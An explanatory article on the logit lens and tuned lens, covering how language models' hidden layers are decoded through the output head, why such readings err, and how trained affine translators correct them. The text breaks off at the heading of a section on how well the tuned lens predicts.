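# Reading the Hidden Layers of Language Models Through Their Output Head: Errors, Corrections and Alternatives

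## What does it mean to read a hidden layer through the output head?

The logit lens is a method for inspecting the inside of a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model predicts the next word in a series of steps, called layers, and normally converts only the last layer's result into words. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's result, turning a long string of numbers into a ranked list of words. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020), applying it to OpenAI's GPT-2, and much of the later work on reading hidden layers uses it or tries to fix its errors.

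### From tokens to scores

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A hidden state is the vector for one token position after a given layer.

Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the hidden states at earlier positions, and a feedforward network then processes each position on its own. Both parts add their result to the vector that is already there; neither replaces it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the running sum at each position as a residual stream, from which every layer reads and to which every layer adds. Write h_l for the hidden state after l layers, and F_l for everything that the next layer adds. Then:

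h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

The notation hides one thing. Through attention, F_l depends on the hidden states at earlier positions as well as on h_l.

The output head follows the last layer and works in two steps. First, it normalises the vector to a standard size. The common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. Llama 2 and other newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Second, the output head multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix W_U, which holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The better the vector lines up with a token's direction, the higher that token's raw score, or logit.

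A function called softmax converts the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A real model computes probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens at every position in the text. The vector at position i therefore starts as a representation of token i and ends as a prediction of token i + 1.

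### The lens as a sum cut short

Because every layer only adds, the update rule unrolls. In a model with L layers, the final logits are a function of any earlier hidden state plus all the updates that come after it:

final logits = W_U norm(h_l + F_l(h_l) + F_(l+1)(h_(l+1)) + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1)))

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, define the logit lens as this expression with the later updates set to zero:

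logit lens(h_l) = W_U norm(h_l)

The logit lens needs no training because it uses a classifier that the model already has, the output head. The usual alternative is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states to detect some property, such as part of speech. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) point out in *Lenses* that probing requires a separate probe for each layer and a set of labels fixed in advance.

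The formula also shows that the lens leaves out the updates from later layers. Some of these updates bring in new information, from other positions or from the weights of later layers. Others respond to what h_l already contains, since each layer takes the previous state as its input. If h_l holds a fact in a direction that overlaps with no token's direction in W_U, that fact adds nothing to any logit, so the lens doesn't show it. The next layer may still use that fact to write the answer.

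Ferrando and colleagues show that, if one ignores the change of scale in the normalisation, the logits are a sum of separate contributions, one from the input vector and one from each component of each layer. On that view, a lens reading at layer l is the part of the final score that the input and the first l layers supply directly.

The derivation assumes that the model normalises the input to each layer but not the running sum itself, as most current models do. Early transformers normalised the sum after each block, so their final hidden state is not simply the embedding plus the layer outputs.

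### Measuring a reading against the output

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution q departs from another, p. It is the average of log(p_i / q_i) over tokens drawn from p, and it is zero only if the two are identical. If the three probabilities above are the model's final output and the lens at some layer gives each token one third, the KL divergence is 0.38 bits. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.45 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

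Perplexity compares a distribution with the actual text instead of with another distribution. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigned to each actual next token, so lower is better. A model that always splits its probability evenly among three tokens, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 3.

Ablation is an intervention in which the researcher removes a direction or a component from a hidden state, lets the remaining layers run, and records how the output changes. For example, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) zero out the part of a hidden state that lies along one token's vector and measure the KL divergence between the output before and after. A large change means the model was relying on that direction.

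### The 2020 observations

The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. nostalgebraist ran it on part of the abstract of the paper that announced GPT-3 and decoded the hidden states at each position. (His version applied the normalisation without its learned factors and offsets, a small departure from the formula above.)

He looked first at the top guess at each layer. The very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech or register, and then better ones, though not every position showed all three phases. Where the text read "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which makes "autoreceptor", and later layers settled on "oregressive", which makes the correct word, "autoregressive". The readings converge on the model's final output even when it is wrong.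 After "model with 175", an early guess was "million" and the final one was a comma, while the real text had "billion".

The top guess is only one token from a distribution over 50,257, so he also plotted the rank that each layer gave to the model's final first choice. In most cases, the set of likely tokens had narrowed drastically by the middle layers, even where the leading candidates were not yet in their final order.

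GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, so decoding the input vector before any layer has changed it gives back roughly the input token. In the KL plots, the decoded distribution was already closer to the final output than to the input after a single layer, and it changed smoothly from there. This early jump was surprising because one might expect a gradual change across all the layers. Commenters objected that KL divergence is not a distance and cannot trace a path in this way. When nostalgebraist measured from the input instead, the jump was still there but far smaller. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is high in a list of 50,000, and the rare word "plasma" was preserved strikingly well in a passage where the model had to copy it later.

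A few months earlier, *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) had used much the same technique, applying the output layer of BERT, a model trained to fill in masked words, to all of its hidden layers. In most of the BERT variants tested, the intermediate layers decoded to the input tokens with more than 80% accuracy. The contrast with GPT-2 may be smaller than it seems, because BERT's task is to output the token at the same position. For a sentence without masks, the input and the correct output are the same, so in both models the middle layers decode to something like the output.

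### Why it can work at all

A language model's hidden layers need not give a sensible reading through the output head. nostalgebraist gives the example of a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the vector it receives in some arbitrary way. No information is lost and the predictions are the same, but the intermediate vectors no longer line up with the directions in W_U, so the lens returns gibberish.

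He gives two reasons why real models tend not to do this:

- Residual connections. A layer computes x + f(x), so leaving the vector as it is costs nothing, and the coordinates stay the same from layer to layer unless training finds some reason to change them.
- Weight decay. Training usually penalises the sum of the squared weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. A change of size 1 in a single layer costs 1; ten changes of size 0.1 in ten layers cost 10 × 0.01 = 0.1.

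He thought these explained the smooth refinement well but the sudden departure from the input badly. Kao and colleagues had already doubted that architecture alone could explain BERT's behaviour, because the base and large versions both have residual connections and normalisation, yet their early layers decode with very different accuracy. Researchers therefore need to check for each model whether its middle layers share coordinates with its output head. Belrose and colleagues found model families on which the logit lens fails.

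The rotation example also suggests a second explanation for the "nonsense" phase. An early layer may produce gibberish because it contains nothing word-like yet, or because it contains plenty in directions the head does not match. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) favours the second explanation. In its experiments, tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominated the logit lens's early-layer guesses. The paper attributes this to a probable decoding failure and concludes that the top guesses at those layers are hard to trust. More generally, nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" because he expected the hidden states to hold information that no ranking of tokens would reveal, and he wrote that the method shows "some of what is going on, not all of it".

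### Two questions to put to a lens

The same list of tokens from a lens can be useful for one purpose and not for another. Northeastern University's *Week 1*, a unit of a course on interpretability, uses the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", and the decoded guesses are "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and "trumpet". "Horn" is a reasonable next word. "Jazz" continues the sentence clumsily but labels its subject very well, so judging the layer that produced it depends on whether one wanted to know the next word or the subject.

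Some people want to know what the model would output if it stopped at this layer. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) introduces the logit lens to beginners this way. The lens's reading is an exact answer to the question taken literally, because it is the output of the model with its later layers removed. The question also matters in practice, because a model that could stop early would save computation. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) applies the output head to intermediate layers of eight models to test whether they already predict the same next token as the last layer. To answer this question, one compares the lens's reading with the model's own final distribution, and KL divergence is a natural measure of the difference.

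Others want to know what the layer represents. Ferrando and colleagues also allow for this reading, in which one treats W_U as the weights of a probe with the vocabulary as its classes and asks how much information a hidden state carries about any token. Agreement with the final output is then the wrong measure. Gurnee and colleagues give a prompt whose answer is "red", which the model can reach only by way of "Mars". The logit lens shows both words in the upper layers. Decoding a layer to "Mars" correctly identifies an intermediate step, but a score based on agreement with the output would count it as an error.

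On this second question, there is also a gap between what a layer holds and what the model goes on to use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the logit lens correlational rather than causal, and Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. They saw this difficulty in a workshop with thirteen philosophy graduate students. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of pairs (man and woman, king and queen, actor and actress) that ended with "pilot". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The result was suggestive, but the student did not know how to draw a firm conclusion from it.

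Lincroft and colleagues later built a tool that combines the lens with activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. In their demonstration, the hidden state at the word "Tower" after layer 20 decodes to "France" in first place and "Paris" in third. Copying it into a prompt about the city of the Colosseum changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The demonstration doesn't identify which direction in the hidden state caused the change. Testing that would require ablating the directions for "France" and "Paris" one at a time.

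## Why does a head trained on the last layer misread earlier layers?

During training, the output head receives only final hidden states, so it learns to score only those. An earlier hidden state can differ from them in three ways that cause the head to misread it: later layers may add a fixed amount that the lens leaves out, later layers may move information into other directions, or a few very large coordinates may distort the normalisation. The model itself can still work in all three cases because its later layers, which were trained together with the earlier ones, correct for the difference before the vector reaches the head.

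### A model with three words

A toy model has hidden states of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens. Its unembedding matrix gives "cat" the direction (1, 0), "dog" the direction (0, 1) and "car" the direction (−1, −1). This example leaves out normalisation for now. A token's logit is the dot product of its direction and the hidden state, so the hidden state (2, 0) gives "cat" a logit of 2, "dog" 0 and "car" −2. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

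Suppose a middle layer's state is (2, 0), and the later layers rotate every vector by a quarter turn. The final state is then (0, 2), and the model predicts "dog" with a probability of 0.87. Applying the logit lens to the middle layer gives "cat" with the same probability. The middle layer contained the information needed to predict "dog", but in the direction that the head scores as "cat".

Now suppose there is no rotation, but the middle layer's states all contain a constant (3, 0), which a later layer subtracts. A prompt that contributes (0, 1) then has the middle state (3, 1). The lens computes logits of 3, 1 and −4 and gives "cat" a probability of 0.88. The model subtracts the constant, which leaves (0, 1), and predicts "dog" with a probability of 0.67.

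Subtracting (3, 0) before applying the head would repair this reading. No fixed offset can repair the rotation, because each state needs a different shift to reach its final position. The rotation takes (2, 0) to (0, 2), a shift of (−2, 2), and takes (0, 2) to (−2, 0), a shift of (−2, −2).

To show the effect of normalisation, we can add a third coordinate that the head ignores and divide each state by its root mean square before scoring it. The state (0, 2, 0) has a root mean square of √(4/3), or about 1.15, so it becomes (0, 1.73, 0) and "dog" gets a probability of 0.83. The state (0, 2, 20) has a root mean square of 11.6, which shrinks the second coordinate to 0.17. "Dog" falls to 0.39, with "cat" at 0.33 and "car" at 0.28. If a later layer removes the 20, the model still predicts "dog" at 0.83.

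In this example "dog" stays in first place because dividing every logit by the same number can't change their order. The large coordinate distorts the probabilities, and therefore KL divergence and perplexity, but not the ranking. The ranking can change once the head gives that coordinate any weight. If we change the direction of "car" to (−1, −1, 0.5), the reading of (0, 2, 0) stays the same, but (0, 2, 20) gives "car" a probability of 0.48 and "dog" 0.28.

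Normalisation also removes information about a vector's length. The state (0, 0.1, 0) normalises to the same vector as (0, 2, 0), so a weak early signal for "dog" gets the same 0.83 as a strong prediction.

### What later layers add on average

The logit lens sets the updates from all later layers to zero. Belrose and colleagues point out that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If those updates have a non-zero average, the head may have learned to depend on that average as a constant part of its input. Removing it then gives the head a vector unlike any it received in training.

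They make the same point about ablation. A direction in the hidden state may have a large value that barely varies from text to text. This value carries almost no information about the text, but setting it to zero can badly damage the output because the rest of the computation depends on that value. In their experiments, they therefore replace the value along a direction with its average.

Some evidence suggests that later layers remove part of what earlier layers added. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, used ten maths problems to compare each layer's update in Llama 3.1 70B with the vector the model adds it to. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. After a short positive phase near the start, the similarity was negative for most of the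 first half of the network, so the updates partly cancelled what was already there. Around the middle it became positive, and the updates began to strengthen what was there.

A lens reading from the first half of that model therefore includes material that later layers partly erase. A negative cosine doesn't show whether the erased part is a constant, like the (3, 0) in the example, or specific to each prompt. The erased part may also be small. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) found that updates are roughly at right angles to the residual stream at every depth in the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models.

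### Lens bias

A constant that the lens does not remove pushes every reading towards the same tokens. Belrose and colleagues measure this effect at each layer as the lens bias, which is the KL divergence between the lens's token probabilities and the model's final output probabilities after each is averaged over all positions in a dataset.

In the three-word model, suppose that half the prompts contribute (1, 0) and half (0, 1), with the constant (3, 0) added to both. The model's average probability is 0.455 each for "cat" and "dog", while the lens averages 0.93 for "cat" and 0.07 for "dog". The lens bias is 1.4 bits.

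Belrose and colleagues found a lens bias of around 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open-source model built to imitate GPT-3. A bias of 4 bits means that the lens's average probability for the tokens the model goes on to predict is typically too low by a factor of 16. The bias was this large even with a more generous version of the lens, which runs the model's last layer before applying the head.

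For comparison, the same quantity between the final outputs of two other models, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, was 0.0068 bits. The larger Pythia has 75 times as many parameters, yet the gap between the two models in how common they make each token is several hundred times smaller than the gap between most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, read through the lens, and that model's own output.

The 4 to 5 bits are the combined effect of all three problems, because a rotated or badly scaled state can also favour some tokens over others. A low lens bias also doesn't prove that the lens reads a layer correctly. For example, if the later layers of the three-word model swapped the two coordinates, and "cat" and "dog" were equally common, the lens would have zero bias despite being wrong on every prompt.

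Lens bias can produce a false finding, as a test on images shows. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) feeds patches of photographs into a language model through a trained adapter and reads their hidden states as words. The test used six pictures of dogs and six of cats. The score was how often "dog" outranked "cat" on patches showing a dog, minus how often it did so on patches showing a cat.

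With the logit lens, "dog" scored higher than "cat" on the cat's own patches until about layer 45. Someone who looked only at the dog pictures would have concluded that the model recognised dogs. The score was unreliable before about layer 50, and it fell to zero near layer 25 and again at layers 41 to 43. The Jacobian lens, which corrects the reading with derivatives taken through the later layers, separated dogs from cats from the first layer on, so the early layers already contained the information. The test used only twelve pictures, and the result did not hold for three Qwen models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, where the logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens in late layers.

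### Can a biased reading be a belief?

Belrose and colleagues argue that, because the logit lens is biased, its readings from successive layers cannot be interpreted as the model revising its predicted word as evidence accumulates.

The argument rests on the principle that a rational forecaster may expect her estimate to change, but shouldn't expect it to rise or fall on average. Suppose she puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 30%, but expects that by Friday she will, on average, have raised it to 50%. Then she has reason to say 50% now. If she stays at 30%, someone else who foresees the change can bet against her and win on average.

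The same bet works against a biased lens. In the three-word model, suppose a ticket pays one dollar if the next word is "dog", and its price in dollars is the probability the lens gives to "dog". The ticket costs 7 cents on average. If the text follows the model's final probabilities, it pays 45 cents on average, for an average profit of about 39 cents. A buyer who knows the direction of the bias can repeat the bet indefinitely.

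This argument about the readings seems essentially right to me, because coherent beliefs have the same average at every layer and the logit lens's readings do not. But the argument depends on the choice of text. A sensible forecaster may be right on average about English prose and wrong about maths problems, so a bias measured only on maths problems would not show that her beliefs are incoherent. Belrose and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring bias on held-out text from the kind of data used in pretraining.

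We also can't infer anything about the model's own computation from this argument. In the three-word model, subtracting (3, 0) before applying the head removes the bias, so the layer may contain a coherent forecast that the lens distorts. Belrose and colleagues themselves hold that layers refine a prediction step by step. As evidence, they compared each layer's update in Pythia 6.9B with the direction that would most increase the model's error. In every layer, the update pointed away from that direction at least 95% of the time. The cosine similarities were small, never above 0.05 in magnitude, but virtually all of them were below −0.0006, compared with only 5% for pairs of random vectors of the same dimension.

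Early layers can still favor frequent tokens when the bias is greatly reduced. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* uses the tuned lens, which passes each hidden state through a trained correction and has far less bias. On Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most frequent tokens was the top guess more than 75% of the time in the first layer, compared with 33% in the last. By the last layer, the model had replaced about 80% of those early guesses. Llama 3 8B showed a similar pattern.

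A buyer could not necessarily exploit this too, because top guesses can often be wrong even when the probabilities behind them are unbiased. A forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30% of days will call every day dry and be wrong on 30% of them, though her probabilities are unbiased. The paper gives a similar explanation, that early layers have little context, so the most common tokens are the best available guess. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent are harder to explain this way. When one of them was the top guess in the first layer, the model later replaced it almost every time. That fits a coherent forecast only if the lens had given the token a very low probability, and a count of top guesses doesn't measure that.

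### Directions that drift

The rotation in the three-word model happens all at once. In real models, the change seems to be mostly gradual. Belrose and colleagues measured it in Pythia 12B with covariance matrices. A covariance matrix records how much each coordinate of the hidden state varies across texts, and how each pair of coordinates varies together. For two layers with matrices A and B, the similarity is:

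similarity(A, B) = Σ_ij A_ij B_ij / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

Here ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. Dividing by it keeps layers from looking different merely because their vectors are longer.

Two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 dominated the comparison. Once the researchers left these out, similarity fell smoothly as the number of layers between the two layers being compared grew. But the final layer's covariance often differed sharply from that of the layers just before it. This is a problem for the logit lens because the head was trained on the final layer's output.

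Gradual drift also fits another of their experiments. They deleted the layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time and measured the loss on held-out text. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely changed the loss. A layer can evidently work with the vector its neighbour would normally receive, so adjacent layers must use much the same directions, even if distant ones don't.

However, covariance is an indirect measure of drift. If the later layers of the three-word model swap "cat" and "dog", and the two are equally common, the covariance matrix stays the same while the meaning of each coordinate changes. A layer that adds new information also changes the covariance, even if it doesn't move anything that was already there.

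### Outlier dimensions

Some real models have hidden-state values much larger than the 20 in the three-word model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) recorded the largest value in the hidden states of several models. It reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Llama 3 8B and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it rose gradually to only 30 to 40 in the final layers.

A single very large value in a hidden state makes the normalisation shrink all the others. Suppose a hidden state has 1,600 numbers, and all but one are about 1 in size. If the exception is 40, the root mean square is about 1.4, and dividing by it shrinks the other numbers by about 30%. If the exception is 8,000, the root mean square is about 200, and the other numbers shrink to about 0.005.

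The same study found that, in models with very large values in their middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50 to 90% of the variance there. In the models with gradual growth, it took hundreds of directions.

The residual stream can carry such large values with little harm because each layer normalises only its own input. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that the size of the residual stream hardly matters when the model computes its output, though it does matter for the gradients during training.

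Very large values seem to come mainly from the feedforward networks. According to *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025), they first appear in the feedforward network of the first layer in LLaMA, GPT-2 and Qwen models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that removing the feedforward network from the layer where such values emerge made them fade in deeper layers. They persisted when only the normalisation in front of that network was removed, although the normalisation strongly influenced their size.

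Outliers distort the lens's reading only if they differ between the layer it reads and the last one. In LLaMA models, the final layers produce large values of their own, independently of those already in the residual stream. The mismatch can therefore be the reverse of the one in the example. Suppose that the final states of the three-word model always contain the 20, and that the head has learned token directions ten times as long to compensate. An earlier state without the 20 then gives "dog" a logit of about 17, so the lens assigns it a probability near 100%, while the model's own probability is only 83%.

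Outliers are only a limited explanation. The normalisation treats each position separately, so a huge value at the first token doesn't affect readings at other positions, and a maximum over the whole text doesn't show how many positions have outliers. The head also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, which can shrink an outlier after normalisation. *Model Internal Sleuthing* finds large outliers in GPT-2 models too, although the logit lens first worked on GPT-2.

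Deleting the outliers is not a safe fix either. Belrose and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing a single outlier direction drastically harmed a model's performance.

### The failures of 2023

In 2021, well before anyone measured these causes, nostalgebraist found that the lens extracted almost nothing useful from the GPT-Neo models. He tried keeping the last layer in the lens, so that the hidden state passed through that layer and then the head. Belrose and colleagues found that this only partly worked. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, the extended lens still gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

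They reported a different failure on two other models, the multilingual BLOOM and Meta's small OPT-125M. In more than half the layers, the top token was often the input token, the word already at that position, instead of a plausible next word. On the smallest BLOOM, with 560 million parameters, the lens often gave the input token a very high probability.

When the lens returns the input token, it fails only if the researcher wants the model's prediction at that layer, since the hidden state may well still contain that token. But a researcher who compares BLOOM with GPT-2 would be comparing information about BLOOM's input with GPT-2's tentative prediction of the output. Belrose and colleagues warn that the kind of information the lens extracts varies across models and layers.

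### Measurements on newer models

The problem also occurs in models newer than GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT. Lombardo and colleagues trained affine corrections for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. On the two largest, the corrected lens ranked the token the model finally predicts first, among about 100,000 in the vocabulary, at about 20% of positions from layer 1 onwards. The logit lens almost never did so until the final phase of the network, which covers roughly the last fifth of the layers on average across the eight models.

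The 20% figure may overstate how much information about the text layer 1 contains. An offset alone can make a lens favour common tokens, and in Pythia-6.9B the ten most common tokens made up a third of all final predictions. Even so, if the logit lens doesn't show the final prediction in the first four-fifths of these models' layers, that is poor evidence that the prediction is absent there.

This affects how to read results such as those of Csordás and colleagues, who applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 70B and compared each layer with the final output. From about the middle of the network, the KL divergence fell and the overlap between the two lists of top five tokens rose sharply. They concluded that the second half of the model mainly refines its prediction. The lens would produce the same curve if the prediction had formed earlier in directions that the head does not match. But their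 conclusion is also supported by an experiment without the lens, in which they skipped layers and recorded the effect on the rest of the computation. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the work of later layers, and almost none on later tokens.

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) applied the logit lens to a larger set of 50 models and measured how much the reading changes from one layer to the next. The median change was 3.0 bits per byte of text, with a standard deviation of 13. By comparison, the median difference between final outputs was 2.2 bits per byte for two models of different types and 0.40 for a model and its fine-tuned version. The typical change between adjacent layers of one model, as read by the lens, is therefore larger than the typical difference between the outputs of two models of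 different types. This change includes both real computation and misreading, which the measurement doesn't separate. Models of the same type had similar profiles, which suggests that the lens's behaviour depends more on the type of model than on the individual model.

*Label-free steering* (2026) trained small vectors that Qwen2.5-7B adds at every layer to improve its maths, then compared them with the token directions. Up to 61% of the way through the network, the matching tokens were noise. "Solve" and "solving" appeared at about 70%, and words such as "Therefore" dominated the final layers. The vectors are learned additions, not hidden states, so they are only indirect evidence about the lens.

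Some researchers now avoid the early layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, uses the logit lens only on the last ten layers because earlier readings can be poorly calibrated. It treats the results as a sign of what one can decode, not as direct evidence of what causes the output.

The errors do not always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can explain the behaviour of closed ones, repeated its layer-by-layer analysis with a tuned lens on 100 prompts and found no sign that the choice of lens had a significant impact. The check used a single training run for each lens and covered only some of the layers. Still, some studies should be less affected than others, because some of the error can cancel out. In the three-word model without normalisation, the constant (3, 0) adds 3 to the logit of "cat" on every prompt,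 so it cancels out when one compares two prompts at the same layer, but not when one compares two layers or two tokens.

### Why some families are harder to read

One possible cause is weight tying, the use of one matrix for both input and output. GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B and Google's Gemma tie their weights, while Pythia and Llama 3 do not. Qwen3 ties them in models of up to 4 billion parameters but not in those of 8 billion or more.

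Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that tying has a drawback, even though it means vectors enter the model in the head's own coordinates, which might be expected to help the lens. They compared tied and untied training runs of OLMo-1B. After a linear alignment, the shared matrix had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's output matrix and only 0.53 with its input matrix. In the first thousand training steps of a tied model, about 70% of the gradient reaching the shared matrix came from the output side. The early layers therefore have to work with input vectors that training has shaped mostly for scoring.

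To test the effect on early layers, they trained a tuned lens on each model and recorded the KL divergence that remained at the input layer:

| Tied model | Untied model | Tied (bits) | Untied (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | OLMo-1B-0724 | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Pythia-2.8B | 17 | 7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | 25 | 12 |

The tied model does worse in every pair, but the size of the gaps is hard to trust. A lens that gave all tokens the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most log2 of the vocabulary size, which is 15.6 bits for GPT-Neo's 50,257 tokens and about 17 bits for Qwen3's roughly 150,000. The tied models in those two pairs score worse than such a lens would, which suggests that their translators had not finished training. The two Qwen3 models also differ in size, and the two OLMo models differ in the version of their training data. Lopardo and colleagues had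 one training run per setting, and they caution that later layers may make up for the difference.

These figures also measure the error that remains after a trained correction, and a model can do badly on that measure even if the plain logit lens works reasonably well on it, as it does on GPT-2. GPT-Neo ties its matrices just as GPT-2 does, but the logit lens fails on GPT-Neo, so tying alone cannot explain the failure.

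The normalisation may matter too. LayerNorm removes any constant shared by all coordinates, while RMSNorm leaves it in. This difference does not explain the case of GPT-Neo, which uses LayerNorm as GPT-2 does. The learned factors may also cause errors. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) found that the factors in RMSNorm generally grow with depth. They often reach about 100 in models with standard attention, but are typically about 2 in models with linear attention, a variant that needs less compute. Each layer thus weighs the coordinates of the residual stream by its own factors, and the lens replaces these with the factors of the output head.

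Choices in the attention mechanism also affect the outliers. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) trained small models from scratch and found that QK-normalisation, which normalises the vectors that attention compares, suppressed the outliers. The paper also tested whether outliers arise because the same vector serves as both workspace and output, by giving the model a separate channel that only the output head reads. The outlier reappeared in that channel, on the same coordinate as in the workspace.

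Finally, some of the variation may come from chance in training. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens's perplexity varied more than the tuned lens's across independently trained Pythia models, which share an architecture and training data and differ mainly in size. To measure how much of the variation comes from tying, one would have to train the same model several times on the same data, with and without tying, and apply the plain logit lens to each. The two OLMo-1B runs come closest to this, but there is only one tied run and one untied run.

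## How does a trained adapter for each layer correct the reading?

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens to correct the errors of the logit lens. It keeps the model's own output head but places a trained affine map, called a translator, between each layer and the head. The translator converts a middle layer's hidden state into a form the head can decode as if it came from the final layer. This conversion is necessary because the model may rotate, shift or stretch its representations from layer to layer, according to the documentation for the accompanying software, FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens*.

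### An offset and a matrix

The simplest repair is to add a fixed vector b_l to every hidden state at layer l before applying the head:

debiased logit lens(h_l) = W_U norm(h_l + b_l)

The offset can stand in for the average of the updates that the logit lens leaves out. In the three-word model, the right offset is (−3, 0), which cancels the constant in the middle states.

An offset can't undo a rotation, so the tuned lens also has a learned matrix A_l:

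tuned lens(h_l) = W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l)

If the later layers rotate every vector by a quarter turn, the correct matrix sends (x, y) to (−y, x). It takes (2, 0) to (0, 2), which the head decodes as "dog". If the later layers subtract the constant (3, 0) before rotating, the adapter also needs an offset. A prompt that contributes (2, 0) then has the middle state (5, 0). The matrix turns this into (0, 5), and adding the offset (0, −3) gives (0, 2).

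The matrix can also deal with outlier dimensions, because it acts before the normalisation. In the earlier example with an outlier of 20, a matrix that sets the third coordinate to zero raises the probability of "dog" from 0.39 back to 0.83.

The offset can also preserve information about a vector's length. The logit lens gives the same prediction for (0, 0.1, 0) and (0, 2, 0). Adding an offset of (0, 0, 1) to both gives "dog" a probability of 0.39 for the shorter vector and 0.80 for the longer one.

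A translator receives the hidden state at only one position, so it can't supply what later attention layers bring in from elsewhere in the text. It also can't reproduce a computation that isn't affine. For example, if the later layers produce "dog" when the two coordinates have the same sign and "cat" when the signs differ, no choice of A_l and b_l gives the right answer in all four cases. This limit is useful because a more powerful adapter could compute the answer itself, and its readings would then be evidence about the adapter instead of the layer.

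### Why the target is the model's own output

Belrose and colleagues leave the model unchanged and train a separate translator for each layer. The loss is the KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's distribution, averaged over positions in the training text. It is large when the lens gives a low probability to a token that has a high probability in the model's final distribution.

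Training the lens to predict the actual next token instead would reward it for finding information that the model itself doesn't use. In nostalgebraist's example, GPT-2 predicted a comma instead of "billion". If some direction in a middle layer indicated "billion", a lens trained on the text would learn to use that direction to predict the word. Training on the model's output doesn't reward this. It also gives the lens the probabilities of all tokens at each position to learn from, while the text supplies only one correct token.

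This target makes the lens less suited to showing what a layer represents, because training rewards the lens for predicting the final answer even where the layer is still computing an intermediate concept.

Training on this loss should also reduce lens bias. If a lens had a separate adjustable offset for every token's logit, its average probabilities on the training text would match the model's exactly at the minimum of the loss. If it gave "the" too high a probability on average, for example, lowering that token's offset would reduce the loss further. A translator has only one offset for each coordinate of the hidden state, far fewer than one for each token, and its output is then normalised, so it can match the averages only approximately.

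Every translator starts as the identity, with A_l leaving the vector unchanged and b_l set to zero, so training starts from the logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. Belrose and colleagues report that training a full set of translators takes under an hour on a single machine with eight A40 GPUs.

### Why not train a new head for each layer?

One could instead give each layer its own unembedding matrix, but this would take many more parameters. For the largest GPT-2, the counts are:

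| | One layer | All 48 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Translator (1,600 × 1,600 matrix plus offset) | 2.6 million | 123 million |
| New unembedding matrix (50,257 × 1,600) | 80 million | 3.9 billion |

The whole model has only 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio between the two options is roughly the vocabulary size divided by the width of the hidden state, so the saving is greatest for models with large vocabularies, such as BLOOM, whose vocabulary has over 250,000 tokens.

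Belrose and colleagues also found that new unembedding matrices needed considerably more training steps and larger batches than translators, and often ended with worse perplexity. Translators reuse the model's own head, so they don't have to relearn each token's direction.

### How well the tuned lens predicts

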